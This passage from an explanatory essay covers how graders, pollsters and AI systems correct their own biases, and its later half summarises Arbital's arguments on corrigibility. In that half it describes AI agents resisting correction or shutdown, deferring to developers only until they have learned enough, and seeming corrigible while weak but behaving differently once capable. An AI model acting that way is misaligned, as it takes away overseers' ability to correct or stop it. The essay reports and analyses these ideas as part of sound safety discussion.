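With a gain below 1, the bias shrinks without changing direction. Between 1 and 2, the grader overshoots each time, but by less and less. At exactly 2, he swings between equal errors in opposite directions, and above 2, every correction makes the error larger. He can bring his error close to zero without knowing the original bias, as long as he responds to each report with a gain below 2.

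A gain of 1 looks ideal in the table, but only because the feedback is exact. If each report contains a random error with standard deviation *s*, and the errors are independent, the variance of the residual bias eventually settles at:

*g* × *s*² / (2 − *g*)

If *s* is three points and the gain is 1, the residual bias has a standard deviation of three points, because the grader copies the whole random error into his next correction. A gain of 0.5 reduces this to about 1.7 points, and a gain of 0.2 to one point. However, a lower gain corrects the bias more slowly, and a gain of 0.2 needs about ten rounds to remove 90% of the original bias.

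People steering a cursor can get ten rounds of feedback in about a minute. British pollsters would need ten general elections, which could take decades, and the bias in their polls would probably change in the meantime. Correcting a bias in small steps therefore works poorly for pollsters unless they can get feedback more often, for example by tracking how panel members change their answers about past votes.

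Delays can also cause overshooting. Suppose the grader always receives last term's error instead of this term's, and corrects for all of it. If his error has been eight points for two terms, it will go to 0, −8, −8, 0 and 8 over the next five terms and keep cycling, because he corrects errors he has already removed. A pollster could do the same by changing the turnout model before seeing the effect of a new sample. With this delay, the grader must keep his gain at or below 0.25 to avoid overshooting.

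The feedback must also measure the error the correction is meant to reduce. In the reaching experiments, the unconscious process reduced a different error and moved the cursor away from the target. Similarly, a company that adjusted a hiring model until it chose equal numbers of men and women could make its individual decisions worse.

### Hiding the information or making fewer errors

If the grader marks essays without knowing who wrote them, nobody has to calculate how much favouritism to subtract. Friends who would have received 1, 3, 5 and 7 extra points all receive none, whereas a fixed correction would leave the differences between them. Blind marking also does no harm to an essay the grader would have marked fairly anyway. Somebody still has to know which information to hide, and Christian and Mazor note that knowing a fact can sometimes lead to a fairer decision than being blind to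 it.

Christian and Mazor argue that more capable language models won't necessarily be better at imagining how they would answer without the biasing information. A more capable model is better at simulating another mind, but the mind it has to simulate is also more complex. If they are right, their method of sending the question to a copy that doesn't see this information will remain useful. They haven't tested this prediction on newer models, and the extra calls to the model make each decision slower and more expensive.

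If the information can't be hidden, making fewer errors can help without any estimate of the bias. Axt and Lai call this reducing noise. Suppose evaluators make 40 mistakes, 30 favouring White applicants and 10 favouring Black applicants, a difference of 20. If they pay closer attention to the qualifications and make only 20 mistakes, split in the same proportion, the difference falls to 10. As long as the proportion stays the same, making fewer mistakes can't overcorrect, because the difference can shrink to zero but not reverse.

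The referees may have improved in this way, but the foul counts that Pope and colleagues used can't show whether the referees made fewer mistakes. Researchers could find out by comparing each call with a panel's judgement of the game recording. If referees had become more accurate in general, wrong calls should have become less common for players of both races, even when the crew was of the player's own race.

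### Leaving the correction to someone outside

Blinding doesn't help a grader who is too harsh on everybody, because there is no single piece of information to hide. He could try to estimate his harshness, but he would be using the same standard that made him harsh. An outsider with a different standard might notice the problem more easily.

AI researchers discuss a more extreme version of this problem in work on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let its developers correct it or shut it down. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an undated page on Arbital, a site Yudkowsky reportedly wrote most of, considers an agent whose developers may have made mistakes in its goals, in how it reasons about those goals, and in how it would try to repair them. The agent therefore can't safely rely on its own estimate of how much to correct.

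According to Arbital, a corrigible agent would reason as if it were incomplete and people outside it were trying to complete it. If it calculated that some drastic action would be extremely valuable, it would doubt the calculation and ask them before acting. It might predict how they would correct it, but it would still let them do so because the prediction could also be wrong. GPT-4.1's poor guesses at its own blinded answers are a much simpler example of a system wrongly predicting its own correction.

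Making an agent uncertain about its goals may not solve this problem. According to Arbital, the simplest version of such an agent would average over the goals it considers possible, pick the action with the best expected result, and go ahead. This is like the grader calculating the best correction from his range of possible biases. The calculation accounts for uncertainty about the size of the bias, but not for the possibility that the range itself is wrong.

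Developers could tell the agent that its true goal depends on what they want. Arbital warns that a sufficiently advanced agent might then treat its developers as a source of information, and even take them apart to study them. Once it had learned everything it thought relevant, it would have no further reason to listen to them. But its method of learning from them might be faulty, which is why the developers want to keep the ability to correct it.

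*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a more hopeful approach, in which an agent tries to satisfy a human's preferences without initially knowing what they are. In one example, a babysitting robot normally takes the children to the park on Saturdays. When the park catches fire and their mother blocks the door, an assistance-game robot can infer that she doesn't want them to go, whereas a robot with fixed instructions would still try to leave. This is an improvement if the robot interprets her behaviour correctly. Arbital's objection is that a robot with a faulty way of interpreting it could become confident about the wrong goal and stop deferring to her.

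A reader of the Arbital page asked whether it would help if almost every possible goal made a wrong action disastrous. The agent might then take only small steps until it was more certain, and disturbing its developers might no longer seem worth the risk. This is close to the argument for deliberately overcorrecting. It could make an agent more cautious, but an agent that underestimated the danger of an action would still take it, however bad it considered mistakes in general.

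Arbital describes a hope that corrigibility has a fairly simple core, which would be the same even if aliens were building the agent. Its general page on corrigibility contrasts this idea with proposals for particular abilities, such as letting people interrupt an agent safely. In an interview summarised by Wilbin, the researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal. He argues that any other main goal, such as curing cancer, would give the agent reasons to resist correction.

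Training such a disposition wouldn't remove the need for testing. Arbital warns that an agent might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave differently when it applies the same principle with greater intelligence. It recommends adding specific safeguards, such as a suspend button and cautious planning, and treating general corrigibility as a second line of defence. Learning from feedback has the same limit, because feedback on a weaker agent may not show how a stronger one will behave.

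A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* doubts that correction will be so difficult, saying that language models stop resisting shutdown when told that it is all right, and will even let someone delete and replace them. If so, giving a model a task doesn't inevitably make it resist. But the comment concerns particular models and instructions, so it doesn't resolve the worry raised on Arbital about more capable systems.

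The evidence for the opposite view is also difficult to assess. The same post defends the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation whose researchers are unusually confident that the problem is hard. It says their confidence comes largely from technical intuitions they developed while working on the problem. Experience can produce good intuitions, but outsiders can't tell from the intuitions alone whether the researchers are too confident, or by how much.

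The developers of a perfectly corrigible agent would still have to decide what to correct and by how much. They would be better placed than the university that adjusts the grader's marks without knowing that he adjusts them too, because the agent wouldn't make a hidden correction of its own. But if they overestimated the agent's bias, it would let them overcorrect.
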